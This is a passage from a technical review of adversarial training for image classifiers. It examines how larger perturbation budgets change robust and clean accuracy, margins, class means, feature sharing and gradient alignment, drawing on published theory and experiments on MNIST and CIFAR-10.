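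Training does not change the data, so the class means of the unaltered examples stay the same. The attack moves each class mean toward the other by ε in every feature that the classifier uses. At a budget of 0.3, it moves the mean of one class in the two used features from (1, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.2). The values 0.7 and 0.2 are also the best robust weights for those features.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

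The 2018 model of Tsipras and colleagues has the same structure, except that its strong feature is either right or wrong. Let p be the probability that it is right, say 95%, and let η be the size of each weak feature's mean. A classifier that averages enough weak features is right more than 99% of the time, more often than the strong feature alone.

Because an attack of 2η can reverse the weak features, Tsipras and colleagues could prove a limit on the robust accuracy of every classifier, linear or not. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, a classifier has to be right on some of the 5% of examples whose strong feature is misleading, and on those it must rely on the weak features. The attack can reverse the weak features of an ordinary example and leave its strong feature alone. The result looks just like an unaltered example of the other class with a misleading strong feature, so the classifier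 mislabels it as that class. If the clean error is δ, robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p), or 19δ when p is 95%. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy.

They also proved results for the support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier. Ordinary training gives it more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy against attacks of 2η or more. Adversarial training with any budget below 1 makes it use only the strong feature, which gives it clean and robust accuracy p. With 10,000 weak features, η can be as small as 0.04, so the result covers budgets from 0.08 up to 1. Within this more than twelvefold range, increasing the budget does not reduce clean accuracy any further. The guarantee no longer holds at a budget of 1, because the attack can then set the strong feature to zero.

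Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They also made a classifier robust without adversarial examples by training it only on the well-correlated pixels. When they added more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. Neural networks may drop features for other reasons, such as limited capacity.

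### The norm decides which way the margin moves

In the worked example, the ℓ2 margin of the class mean falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as the training budget grows, while its ℓ∞ margin under the same classifiers rises from 0.20 to 1.00. For a training budget of 0.1, the score at the class mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1. Dividing this score by the Euclidean length of the weights (0.98) gives an ℓ2 margin of 1.12, and dividing it by the sum of the weights (1.3) gives an ℓ∞ margin of 0.85.

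The ordinary classifier has a small ℓ∞ margin because it spreads its weight over 102 features, and an ℓ∞ attack can move all of them by the full amount at once. An ℓ2 attack has to divide its budget among them. Dropping the weak features therefore protects against ℓ∞ attacks but discards information that would help against ℓ2 attacks. A correct measurement may show margins shrinking under adversarial training only because it uses a different norm from the one used in training.

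An ℓ2-limited training attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂ instead of ε‖w‖₁, so robust accuracy is Φ(⟨w, μ⟩/‖w‖₂ − ε) for σ = 1. The budget only subtracts a constant, so the best weights are μ at every budget. Dobriban and colleagues proved that no classifier does better, provided that ε is smaller than the length of μ. With two equally common classes and equal noise, training with an ℓ2 budget therefore does not reduce clean accuracy or drop any feature. In the worked example, clean accuracy would stay at 93% for every ℓ2 training budget below 1.5. Above 1.5, no classifier can do better than guessing against an attack of the same size.

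### Turning towards the line between the class means

When noise varies by direction, as it does in real images, an ℓ2 budget does change the weights. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, analysed two Gaussian classes with any covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. An ordinary classifier uses the weights Σ⁻¹μ, which divides each mean by the variance. A feature with a tiny mean can therefore get a huge weight if it has almost no noise. An attack can exploit this because a small change to that feature changes the score a lot.

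Ilyas and colleagues fitted a mean and a covariance to the data by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the examples most probable, while an attacker moves the examples to make them less probable. The fitted mean remains the true mean. The fitted covariance is

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for equal noise everywhere, and λ falls as the budget grows. The classifier in effect assumes that quiet features are noisier than they really are, and trusts them less.

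The gradient of a linear classifier's score is its weight vector. As Σᵣ becomes more even, the largest possible angle between this gradient and the line joining the class means shrinks. If one feature has variance 1 and another 0.01, that largest angle is about 79° for an ordinary classifier and, by the formula, about 72° at a budget of about 0.06. Ilyas and colleagues offer this to explain why the gradients of robust networks look more recognisable. Their proof holds only for budgets below some value ε₀, which depends on the smallest variance. It also restricts the average size of the attack over all examples, which matches a fixed budget for each example only when there are many features. The theorem compares only the largest possible angles, so the angle need not shrink for every μ.

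*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) covers larger budgets. Kumano uses the best ℓ2-robust classifier as a step in a proof about transformers, and credits earlier work with closely related formulas. The best weights are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ is zero without an attack and rises with the budget. This classifier minimises robust errors directly, and the formula holds for every budget smaller than the length of μ.

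For example, let the first feature have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and let the second have mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1.

| ℓ2 training budget | Weight of the second feature relative to the first | Angle to the line between the means | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 76° | 98.7% |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 39° | 89.0% |
| 0.54 | 0.40 | 10° | 86.0% |

The ordinary classifier relies almost entirely on the second feature, which is weak but has little noise. In this model, a larger budget steadily brings the gradient closer to the visible difference between the classes, and the angle between them approaches zero as the budget approaches 1.02, the length of μ. The larger budget also lowers clean accuracy, and more data cannot reduce that drop. Kumano also proved that such a drop in accuracy can persist with unlimited data.

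This does not carry over to ℓ∞ budgets. In the earlier worked example, the ordinary weights point exactly along the line between the class means. The robust weights make an angle of 42° with that line at a training budget of 0.1, 43° at 0.3 and 48° at 0.6, because dropping features turns them away from it. If closeness to that line made gradients meaningful, ℓ∞ training would have made this classifier's gradients less meaningful, and ℓ2 training would have left them as meaningful as before. Neither calculation tests whether people find the gradients meaningful, and for photographs the line between two class means is the difference between two blurry average images.

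### A class that disappears

The examples so far have two equally common classes. Dobriban and colleagues showed that a large budget can do more damage to a class that is rare or lies between two others, even when overall accuracy barely changes.

In the paper's two-class example, the class means are 1 and −1 along a line, the noise has standard deviation 1, and only 20% of examples are positive. An ordinary classifier predicts the positive class above 0.69. With a training budget of 0.5, the best threshold moves to 1.39, beyond the mean of the positive class. Clean accuracy falls only from about 89% to 86%, but the share of positive examples the classifier recognises falls from 62% to 35%. The attack makes the classes harder to tell apart, so the classifier relies more on the negative class being more common.

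With three classes, the classifier with the best robust accuracy can be one that never predicts one of them. Suppose the means are −1, 0 and 1, and the middle class makes up 30% of the examples and the outer classes 35% each. The best ordinary classifier assigns the interval from −0.35 to 0.35 to the middle class. At a budget of 0.3, an example in that interval is safe only if it lies within 0.05 of zero. Few examples do, and the interval also makes the outer classes easier to attack. Removing the interval, so that the classifier never predicts the middle class, raises robust accuracy from about 46% to 53% and lowers clean accuracy from 60% to 59%. By the formulas of Dobriban and colleagues, the resulting classifier is the best of its kind at that budget.

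The change is also sudden. A region narrower than 2ε cannot protect any example inside it, so the best robust classifier gives the middle class either a region wider than 2ε or none at all. A slight change in the class proportions can cause a jump from one to the other. Dobriban and colleagues expect similar jumps with more classes but have not proved this. If image classifiers behave the same way, one could lose a learned concept completely without its overall accuracy revealing the loss.

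### Hayes's counterexample

Hayes trained linear classifiers with ℓ∞ budgets far above the largest mean, and most of them still labelled unaltered examples well, although according to the worked example nothing is left to learn once the budget exceeds that mean. He used 100 features, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. At training budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4 times the mean, test accuracy reached 100% after about ten passes through the data. At ten times the mean, it averaged between 80% and 90% with the linear loss and cross-entropy, two of the three losses he tried.

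The explanation lies in how gradient descent behaves when it cannot settle. With the linear loss, −y⟨w, x⟩, one training step changes each weight by

step size × ( yxⱼ − ε · sign(wⱼ) )

The first term pulls the weight in the correct direction, by μ on average. The second comes from the attack and always pulls the weight towards zero. When ε is larger than μ, the loss is lowest when every weight is zero. But the steps have a fixed size, so a weight near zero repeatedly overshoots and changes sign.

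The oscillation is uneven because a negative weight rises by ε + μ times the step size, with both terms pushing it up, while a positive weight falls by only ε − μ times the step size, since the terms then push in opposite directions. At ε = 1.5μ, one step up takes five steps to undo, so the weight is positive five times as often as it is negative. In general, the weight is positive for a fraction ½(1 + μ/ε) of the steps, which is 83% at ε = 1.5μ and 55% at ε = 10μ.

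A weight that is positive only 55% of the time is of little use alone, but a hundred such weights together are quite reliable. If the weights oscillate independently and are spread evenly over their range, the expected accuracy at 10μ is about 89%, close to what Hayes observed. With the third loss, the hinge loss, the average weight itself swung between positive and negative during training, and accuracy at 10μ between 0% and 100%.

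The attack never mixes up the labels in a way that matters to this classifier. Its push depends only on the sign of the weight and reverses with it, while the data always pulls in the same direction. The attack also leaves the original example intact apart from a shift, which is the same for every example in a class.

The result is weaker than it first appears. A classifier trained at 10μ has no robustness at that budget, and Hayes does not claim otherwise. Its accuracy depends on training not reaching the minimum. The effect also fades as the budget grows. By the estimate above, accuracy with 100 features would be only about 55% at a budget of 100μ. With a single feature, the classifier is right about 84% of the time if its learned weight is positive and about 16% if it is negative. Hayes reports 84.06% for a budget of 20μ, but the odds of learning a positive weight at that budget are only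 slightly better than even. Finally, the result requires the two class means to lie on opposite sides of zero. If both are positive, training with the linear loss cannot find where to put the boundary, even without an attack.

Hayes tested whether this success carries over to images by training the CIFAR-10 network that failed at 127/255. He used ResNet-18, a standard image network, and PGD with ten steps. Training at 255/255 failed in the same way. For 32/255 he plots the accuracy without stating a number, and he does not count that network among those that failed to learn. One difference from the Gaussian case is that pixel values have limits, so a large enough attack can turn any image mid-grey, whereas a shifted Gaussian example keeps all its information. Hayes takes the contrast as a warning against drawing conclusions about image networks from such simple models, which applies equally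 to the models that count in favour of large budgets.

### How far a robust boundary can stray

A theorem from October 2026 does not assume that the classes are Gaussian. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compared the best robust classifier with the best ordinary one, which assigns each point to the class that is more probable there. They measured the largest distance from any point in one classifier's region for a class to the nearest point in the other classifier's region for that class. For budgets ε between 0 and 1, this distance is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the ordinary classifier's boundary is smooth.

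The two rates come from a tradeoff between ordinary errors and boundary length. An earlier paper, *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024), writes the robust error as the ordinary error plus ε times a kind of boundary length, which counts the examples within ε of the boundary. Shortening the boundary therefore lowers the robust error if it adds few enough ordinary errors. Cutting off a corner to a depth t shortens the boundary in proportion to t, which reduces the second term by about εt. The cut also mislabels an area of about t², where one class is more probable than the other by an amount roughly proportional to t, so it adds about t³ to the ordinary error. Cutting deeper stops lowering the robust error when t is about √ε. Where the boundary is a smooth curve, moving it shortens it much less, so it moves only by about ε.

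Morris and colleagues assume there are two classes, the classifier may take any shape, and training finds the best classifier. The class probabilities must vary smoothly near the ordinary boundary, and the difference between them must grow at least in proportion to the distance from it. The boundary may have corners but no infinitely sharp points. The guarantee applies within a bounded region, and its constant depends on that region, the data, the norm and the number of dimensions.

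The new bound greatly improves on the earlier rate of ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, the earlier rate equals 0.999, so it gives almost no information. But in the smooth case, the constant in the new bound is typically proportional to d, and nobody knows its value for images. The finite-data version also needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with d, which means more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ images for a budget of 0.1 and 3,072 values.

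The worked example with 102 features meets the theorem's assumptions because its ordinary boundary is flat. The robust boundary is tilted from the ordinary one by less than 3° at an ℓ∞ training budget of 0.01, and by 42° at 0.1. The theorem needs a bounded region because the two boundaries get further apart with distance from where they cross. It guarantees that a small enough budget barely moves the boundary, but 0.1 is too large for that in this example.

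## Class means and margins measured in trained networks

If a large budget mixes the classes, a trained image network should compute similar internal features for attacked cats and attacked deer, so the class means should be closer together. The examples of each class should also scatter more widely around their mean. Margins, the distances from images to the decision boundary, should shrink, and so should score gaps.

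No published experiment appears to measure all of these quantities as the training perturbation budget grows past its usual value. Existing studies either stop at 8/255 or measure one quantity at a time.

The distance between class means matters only relative to the scatter of examples around those means. Suppose two means are 10 units apart and examples typically lie 1 unit from their own mean. If a network halves every feature value, the means are 5 units apart and examples typically lie half a unit from their own mean, so every example is still nearest to the same mean.

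### Neural collapse

When an ordinary network keeps training long after it labels every training image correctly, its features settle into a regular arrangement that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) called neural collapse. The features of all training images in a class gather at the class mean. The class means, measured from their average, have equal lengths and point as far away from one another as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), which gives an angle of about 96° for ten classes. The network then assigns each image to the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

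Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether this arrangement survives an attack in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained two image network designs for 400 epochs (passes through the training images), some ordinarily and some adversarially at 8/255. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, random noise about as large as the attack hardly disturbed the arrangement, but the attack destroyed it. The attack moved an image's features from the mean of its own class to almost exactly the direction of another class's mean.

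In the adversarially trained networks, the clean and attacked training images collapsed onto the same class means, though the attacked images scattered somewhat more widely. Training at 8/255 therefore did not draw the class means together on the training data. Su and colleagues also trained networks at 2, 4 and 6/255 and attacked all of them at 8/255. The larger the training budget, the closer the attacked images came to full collapse. This trend is the opposite of what we would expect if large budgets made the learned concepts less meaningful, but the largest training budget tested, 8/255, is only where that concern begins.

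Tidy class means on training images are also weak evidence of a meaningful concept. These networks labelled every attacked training image correctly, and a network large enough to memorise wrong labels could have equally tidy means. Su and colleagues found no collapse on test images, and the robust networks were further from it than the ordinary ones. More scatter on new images is consistent with the suspicion, but equally consistent with a network that has too little data and memorises its training examples.

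Networks trained with the TRADES variant were robust and fitted the training data without collapsing, so a lack of collapse is not a sign of damage either. Their measures of collapse, which shrink as a network collapses, stayed about ten times larger than those of the other robust networks.

### Closer class means can reflect similarity

Under full collapse, the mean for "cat" is as far from "dog" as from "truck", although people see cats as more like dogs than trucks. Some class means may therefore move closer together because the network has learned what those classes have in common.

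Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, found that in CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained at 8/255, the means of the six animal classes lay close together, as did those of the four vehicle classes, while the two groups stayed apart. Ordinary networks grouped the classes less clearly. The training labels contained only the ten classes, so the robust networks learned the two groups without labels for them.

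The same groups appeared when Bai and colleagues removed the non-linear parts of each network, which leaves one weight vector per class. In the robust networks, the cosine between two weight vectors was close to +1 within a group and close to −1 between groups.

Several results suggest that the grouping is useful. Attacks on the robust network often turned one animal into another but rarely turned a vehicle into an animal. Bai and colleagues trained networks on some members of broad categories and tested them on others. On the unseen members, an ordinary network's accuracy at naming the broad category fell from 90.9% to 80.8%, and the accuracy of a network trained at 2/255 fell from 87.9% to 82.5%.

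The most direct evidence comes from adding a penalty that pulls together the outputs for classes in the same group. On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 84.2% to 85.4% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.6% to 47.2%. The gains are small, but both accuracies should have fallen if closer classes meant a worse concept.

Grouping can still go so far that the means for "cat" and "dog" coincide, and the network then loses that distinction, however well it recognises animals. Bai and colleagues could not have detected all the means moving closer together by the same factor, because they divided each class's distances by its largest one. They also did not track how the grouping changed as the budget grew past 8/255.

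### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues came closest to such a sweep in 2025. The score for a class is a weighted sum of features. For each class, they averaged each feature's contribution to this sum over the attacked test images of that class, then took the cosine between the resulting lists of contributions for every two classes. The sum of the positive cosines is a sharing score, which is at most 90 for ten classes. A high sharing score means the network uses the same features for different classes, such as wheels for both cars and trucks.

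The table gives Wei and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy in brackets. The best checkpoint is the point in training when robust accuracy on test images was highest.

| Point in training | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Best checkpoint | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
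| End of training | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

At every budget, feature sharing between classes grows up to the best checkpoint and shrinks afterwards. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a shared feature can both lower and raise the loss. A wheel, for example, helps to tell a car from a cat but also raises the score for "truck". Early in training, the benefit is larger. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by dropping the wheel and relying on features that only cars have, even though this makes it less accurate on new images. This may also explain why Bai and colleagues found groups after 200 epochs, while the class means in Su and colleagues' networks were evenly spaced after 400.

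A larger budget lowers the peak of the sharing score from 25.6 to 17.5, so the classes share fewer features. They should share more if they were blending into one another. The drop could still be a loss of meaning, because a shared feature can be something people recognise, such as a wheel.

Wei and colleagues also proved that such a loss can come from the training objective. In their model, each of three classes has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training gives the shared features zero weight once the budget exceeds ½(μ − σ/√π), but keeps using each class's own feature until the budget reaches μ/2. With μ = σ = 1, training drops only the shared features at budgets between about 0.22 and 0.5, even though using them in this range would make the correct class more likely to outscore any given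 rival under attack. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. The result does depend on the loss function. Softer labels, which give some probability to the other classes, raise the budget at which the shared features disappear.

The measured trend is harder to interpret. The robust accuracies suggest that Wei and colleagues attacked each network at its own training budget, so the networks trained at 16/255 were also tested against stronger attacks. The gap between the scores for 8/255 and 16/255 also depends on the checkpoint, falling from 8.1 at the best checkpoint to 0.6 at the end of training.

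### Margins

Adversarial training does not increase the margin of every image, and *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) explains why. If an image's margin is larger than the perturbation budget, every allowed perturbation leaves the image on the correct side of the decision boundary, and lowering the worst loss among these perturbations raises a lower bound on the margin. If the margin is smaller than the budget, the worst perturbation already puts the image on the wrong side. Training can then lower the loss at that point without moving the boundary away from the original image, and may even move it closer.

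Ding and colleagues tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images at a training budget of 2.5, five times the usual value. The average margin grew during training, and some final margins exceeded 2.5, but 37.8% of the images finished with a margin below 0.05. This share includes misclassified images, which they define as having a margin of zero.

Another experiment in the same paper makes it possible to estimate how margins change with training budget. Ding and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at ℓ∞ budgets of 8, 16 and 24/255 and tested each at eight budgets from 4/255 to 32/255. A correctly labelled image withstands every attack smaller than its margin, so accuracies at many test budgets describe the distribution of margins. The average margins in the table are estimates from the area under the curve of accuracy against test budget. The table uses the networks whose training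 budget rose gradually from zero, because training directly at 24/255 failed.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 | Accuracy at 24/255 | Average margin, all images | Average margin, correctly labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.6% | 46.2% | 12.2% | 1.5% | 8.1/255 | 9.4/255 |
| 16/255 | 70.7% | 47.0% | 21.7% | 6.5% | 8.8/255 | 12.4/255 |
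| 24/255 | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% | 8.3/255 | 14.3/255 |

As the training budget grows, correctly classified images have larger margins but more images are misclassified, so the average margin over all images, with errors counted as zero, hardly changes. The margins of correctly classified images are larger partly because difficult images with small margins become misclassified and drop out of this group. Margins also grow on some images, since the share of all test images with a margin above 16/255 nearly doubles. The true margins are probably somewhat smaller than these estimates, because an attack can miss an adversarial example.

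The prediction of shrinking margins therefore fails for the images that the network still recognises. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, even blame the drop in clean accuracy on margins that are too large. They argue that a uniform budget pushes the boundary further from some images than robustness requires, into regions that belong to other classes. They offer this explanation for accuracy curves in which clean accuracy falls and the gains in robust accuracy shrink as the budget grows.

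A falling average margin would not be specific to large budgets, because it can also fall without adversarial training. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, Wu and Yu trained an ordinary linear classifier to separate the 0s from the 1s in MNIST. Its smallest margin grew throughout training, while its average margin fell. They found the same pattern in ordinary neural networks.

### Score gaps

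Adversarial training shrinks the gap between a classifier's two highest scores. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The gap was much larger in the ordinary networks than in the adversarially trained ones, where it was most often close to zero and rarely above five.

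*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) explains how a network can have smaller score gaps and larger margins at the same time. If the scores change roughly in proportion to the input, then

ℓ∞ margin ≈ score gap / gradient gap

where the gradient gap measures how fast an attack can close the score gap. Adversarial training lowers both. For example, a score gap of 10 with a gradient gap of 1,000 gives a margin of 0.01. If training reduces them to 2 and 40, the margin rises to 0.05, although the score gap is only a fifth as large.

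Lower confidence can also be the correct response to a stronger attack. Suppose a single feature has class means 1 and −1 and standard deviation 1. An attack of size ε moves each mean towards the other class by ε, so the best log-odds score for a value x is 2(1 − ε)x. For an unaltered example at x = 1, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 88% at a training budget of zero and 73% at 0.5. The boundary stays at zero and the margin at 1. The classifier has learned the same concept, but its confidence is lower because an attacker may have moved the example.

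### The 2026 study of MNIST networks

Ismalej and colleagues (2026) tested the widest relative range of budgets, with the largest (32/255) 16 times the smallest (2/255). They trained three networks from different random starting points for each combination of attack and budget, plus three ordinary networks for comparison, for a total of 48. Each network has two hidden layers and was trained on 1,000 MNIST images. All the budgets are below the customary 0.3 for MNIST, since 32/255 is about 0.125.

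All three attacks take a single step along the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by ε. The study's ℓ2 attack scales the gradient to an ℓ2 length of ε, with budgets from 0.125 to 2. Its ℓ∞ attack scales the gradient so that the pixel with the largest gradient moves by ε and the others move less. This makes the ℓ∞ attack much weaker than FGSM, although both stay within the same ℓ∞ ball.

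To see how far an attack moved the features, Ismalej and colleagues compressed the last hidden layer's 64 features to three dimensions. They then checked whether the clean version of each attacked image was among the ten clean images nearest to it. Neighbour recovery is the share of attacked images for which it was. The table gives the results for the networks trained against the ℓ∞ attack. Recovery is averaged over all three attacks, and the last column gives the ordinary networks' results under the ℓ∞ attack.

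| Training and test budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack | Neighbour recovery | Ordinary networks under the ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 89.9% | 85.5% | 0.77 | 83.8% |
| 16/255 | 90.9% | 82.1% | 0.55 | 76.6% |
| 32/255 | 91.4% | 74.1% | 0.30 | 51.4% |

The fall in recovery from 0.77 to 0.30 could reflect the scatter that the suspicion predicts, but it could also come from a stronger test attack. Ismalej and colleagues attacked each network at its own training budget, so the test attack also became four times as large. A stronger attack can cause a large drop without any change in what the network has learned. The ordinary networks had the same weights in every test, yet their recovery under FGSM fell from 0.90 at 2/255 to 0.25 at 16/255.

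In none of the 45 combinations of training attack, test attack and budget did an adversarially trained network's features move further than those of an ordinary network. Clean accuracy, the only measure in the study that does not depend on the test attack, rose with the budget for the networks trained against the ℓ∞ attack. (For those trained with FGSM, it fell from 90.7% at 16/255 to 85.9% at 32/255.)

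Recovery was also low because the networks had trained against small changes and then faced much larger ones. At a nominal 32/255, the ℓ∞ attack changed images by an average ℓ2 length of only 0.64, about the same as FGSM at 8/255. Under the ℓ∞ attack alone, recovery at 16/255 was 0.84 with the features compressed to three dimensions and 1.00 with the original 64 features, so the compression caused that part of the loss.

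### A sweep that would separate the causes

Using the same test attack for every network would remove this confound, but the ranking can then depend on which test budget is chosen. In Ding and colleagues' results, the network trained at 24/255 is less accurate than the one trained at 8/255 when both are tested at 8/255, but more accurate when both are tested at 24/255. A network tends to look worse when the test budget is far from its training budget. The same problem affects the small-budget comparison by Su and colleagues, where the network trained at 2/255 was tested at four times that budget.

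Margins must be measured in the right norm, since ℓ2 margins can fall while ℓ∞ margins rise. They also depend on direction. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) measured how far images can move towards smooth or finely detailed patterns before the predicted label changes. Adversarially trained networks had far larger margins along the finely detailed patterns. Measuring only those directions would overestimate how far the boundary had moved.

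A better experiment could train CIFAR-10 networks of one design at budgets of 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32/255, using several random starts and raising the budget gradually during training. It would test every network on the same images at every test budget, including zero. The clean images are the most informative for class means and scatter, because no attack can distort the comparison. The experiment would also run the same tests on ordinary networks to show how much of each change comes from the attack.

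The researchers would report the scatter relative to the distance between class means, separately for similar and dissimilar classes, at both the best checkpoint and the end of training. They would also report the full distribution of margins in ℓ∞ and ℓ2, with misclassified images kept separate, and would compare score gaps only alongside gradient gaps.

Training some networks at 8/255 with a known share of wrong labels would also help. If the class means and margins of these networks look normal, such measurements cannot detect the suspected damage. If the measurements do reveal the wrong labels, and the networks trained at 24/255 or 32/255 show the same changes on clean test images, the suspicion would have its first direct support from inside a network. The class mean for cats would have to move closer to the mean for trucks as well as the mean for dogs, relative to the scatter within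 each class.

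## Whether features stay recognisable and useful as the budget grows

Over the training budgets researchers have tested, features mostly become easier for people to recognise as the budget grows, while their usefulness on other tasks often peaks and then falls. Most of these tests used small or customary budgets. They measure recognisability and usefulness more directly than class means and margins, which only describe how a network arranges its classes.

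### Images made by large targeted changes

One way to see what a network treats as a cat is to change an image until the network is sure it shows a cat. The method is the PGD attack with two differences: it aims for a chosen class t, and it may move the image much further. Starting from a photograph x₀, it looks for

x* = the x with the highest score for class t, among all x with ‖x − x₀‖₂ ≤ 40

The ℓ2 radius of 40 comes from *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019), which used it on ImageNet photographs. It is a test setting, separate from any training budget, and is about a third of the typical distance between two such photographs. The method produced a grainy version of the original photograph with an ordinary network, but something that resembled the target class with an adversarially trained one. Researchers call the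 gradients of such a network perceptually aligned because following them makes an image look more like the class to a person.

Kaur and colleagues wanted to know whether this depends on adversarial training, so they tried another way of making a classifier robust. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and averages the network's outputs:

smoothed score(x) = average of f(x + n), where every value in n has standard deviation σ

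The underlying networks were trained on noisy images, and each gradient was estimated from 20 noisy copies. The smoothed networks also produced images that resembled the target class. At a noise level (σ) of 0.25, they scattered features of the target class across the picture, while at σ = 1 they tended to draw a single coherent object. The images therefore became more recognisable across the tested values (0.25, 0.5 and 1), even though smoothed networks become less accurate as σ grows.

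This experiment is the most literal test of the idea that a classifier learns less when its training data turn into noise. At σ = 1, the noise in each pixel is typically as large as the whole pixel range, so little more than large shapes would remain visible. Even so, the learned classes looked more coherent. But random noise almost never makes a cat look like a dog, so the experiment tests the effect of obscured images and not of conflicting labels. Kaur and colleagues also judged the pictures by eye.

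Gaziv and colleagues varied the adversarial training budget and used human raters. Recognisability rose as the ℓ2 budget increased to 3, then levelled off or fell slightly at 10, the largest budget tested. That is about half the length of the change that turned a goldfinch into a pineapple, so the experiment probably included few of the conflicts that would matter most.

Networks can have recognisable gradients without training on a large budget. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, cite earlier work that found them in networks trained with small budgets. They also produced such gradients without training on attacked images, by adding a penalty to ordinary training when a network's gradients pointed away from examples of the target class. One version of the penalty favoured gradients that pointed from each image towards the mean of the target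 class, and another favoured gradients that pointed towards the nearest image of that class. The resulting networks were substantially more robust than ordinary ones.

### Scoring the direction of the gradient

Judging pictures by eye makes it hard to compare many budgets. According to Ganz and colleagues, perceptual alignment has no quantitative measure, partly because there are countless equally good ways to make an image look more like a cat. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, instead compared the gradient with one sensible direction, from an image to the closest possible image of the class that the network is most easily fooled into choosing. Their alignment score is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the gradient that moves the image towards that class. It is 1 if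 the two directions agree and 0 if they are at right angles.

In a linear two-class problem, alignment and margins are directly linked. Take two images x₁ and x₂ of different classes, and let m₁ and m₂ be their ℓ2 margins, negative for a misclassified image. Then

m₁ + m₂ = ‖x₂ − x₁‖₂ · cos(angle between the gradient and the line from x₁ to x₂)

This is because the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so the two margins add up to the distance between the images in the gradient's direction. If the images are 0.3 apart, the margins add up to 0.3 when the gradient points straight from one image to the other, and to 0.15 when it points 60° away from that line.

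Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues tested the theory on two classes of points lying on spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The theory predicts that the average margin is 0.15 times the alignment score, and they measured ratios between 0.148 and 0.151. The formula is only a guide for trained image networks because they are not linear.

For a given image in MNIST or CIFAR-10, nobody knows the closest possible image of another class, such as the deer closest to a photograph of a frog. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues therefore searched the outputs of an image generator for the picture of the requested class closest to the original. On a synthetic dataset of squares, where they knew the right answer, this search gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.66 to the correct one. The generated CIFAR-10 images usually resembled the requested class, but failed more often for aeroplanes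 and for photographs with white backgrounds.

The first experiment compared ordinary networks with networks adversarially trained at one ℓ∞ budget per dataset. The second used five networks trained at each of six or seven budgets to calculate how closely alignment followed robustness, measured as the attack size that made a network misclassify half the test images. The table gives both results.

| Dataset | Alignment, ordinary training | Alignment, adversarial training | Correlation with robustness across budgets |
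|---|---|---|---|
| Two spheres | 0.659 | 0.851 | 0.818 |
| Synthetic squares | 0.026 | 0.222 | 0.883 |
| MNIST, 3s and 5s only | 0.171 | 0.345 | 0.861 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.016 | 0.081 | 0.280 |
| MNIST | 0.075 | 0.181 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.041 | 0.996 |

Adversarial training increased alignment on all six datasets, and on five of them the more robust networks were clearly better aligned. These correlations compare alignment with robustness, so they don't directly test the suspicion that too large a budget makes the learned concepts less meaningful. If the largest budget made a network both less robust and less aligned than the next largest budget did, the correlation would stay high even though the suspicion was right.

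The networks in the two alignment columns were also trained with budgets far below the level at which labels conflict. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues scaled pixels from −1 to 1, so their budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10 correspond to 0.15 and about 1.3/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

Even after adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 score is a cosine of only 0.041, or an angle of about 88°. Pairs of random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02, positive or negative, that average to zero, so the gradients point the right way on average, but only slightly. Errors in the generated images probably lower the score.

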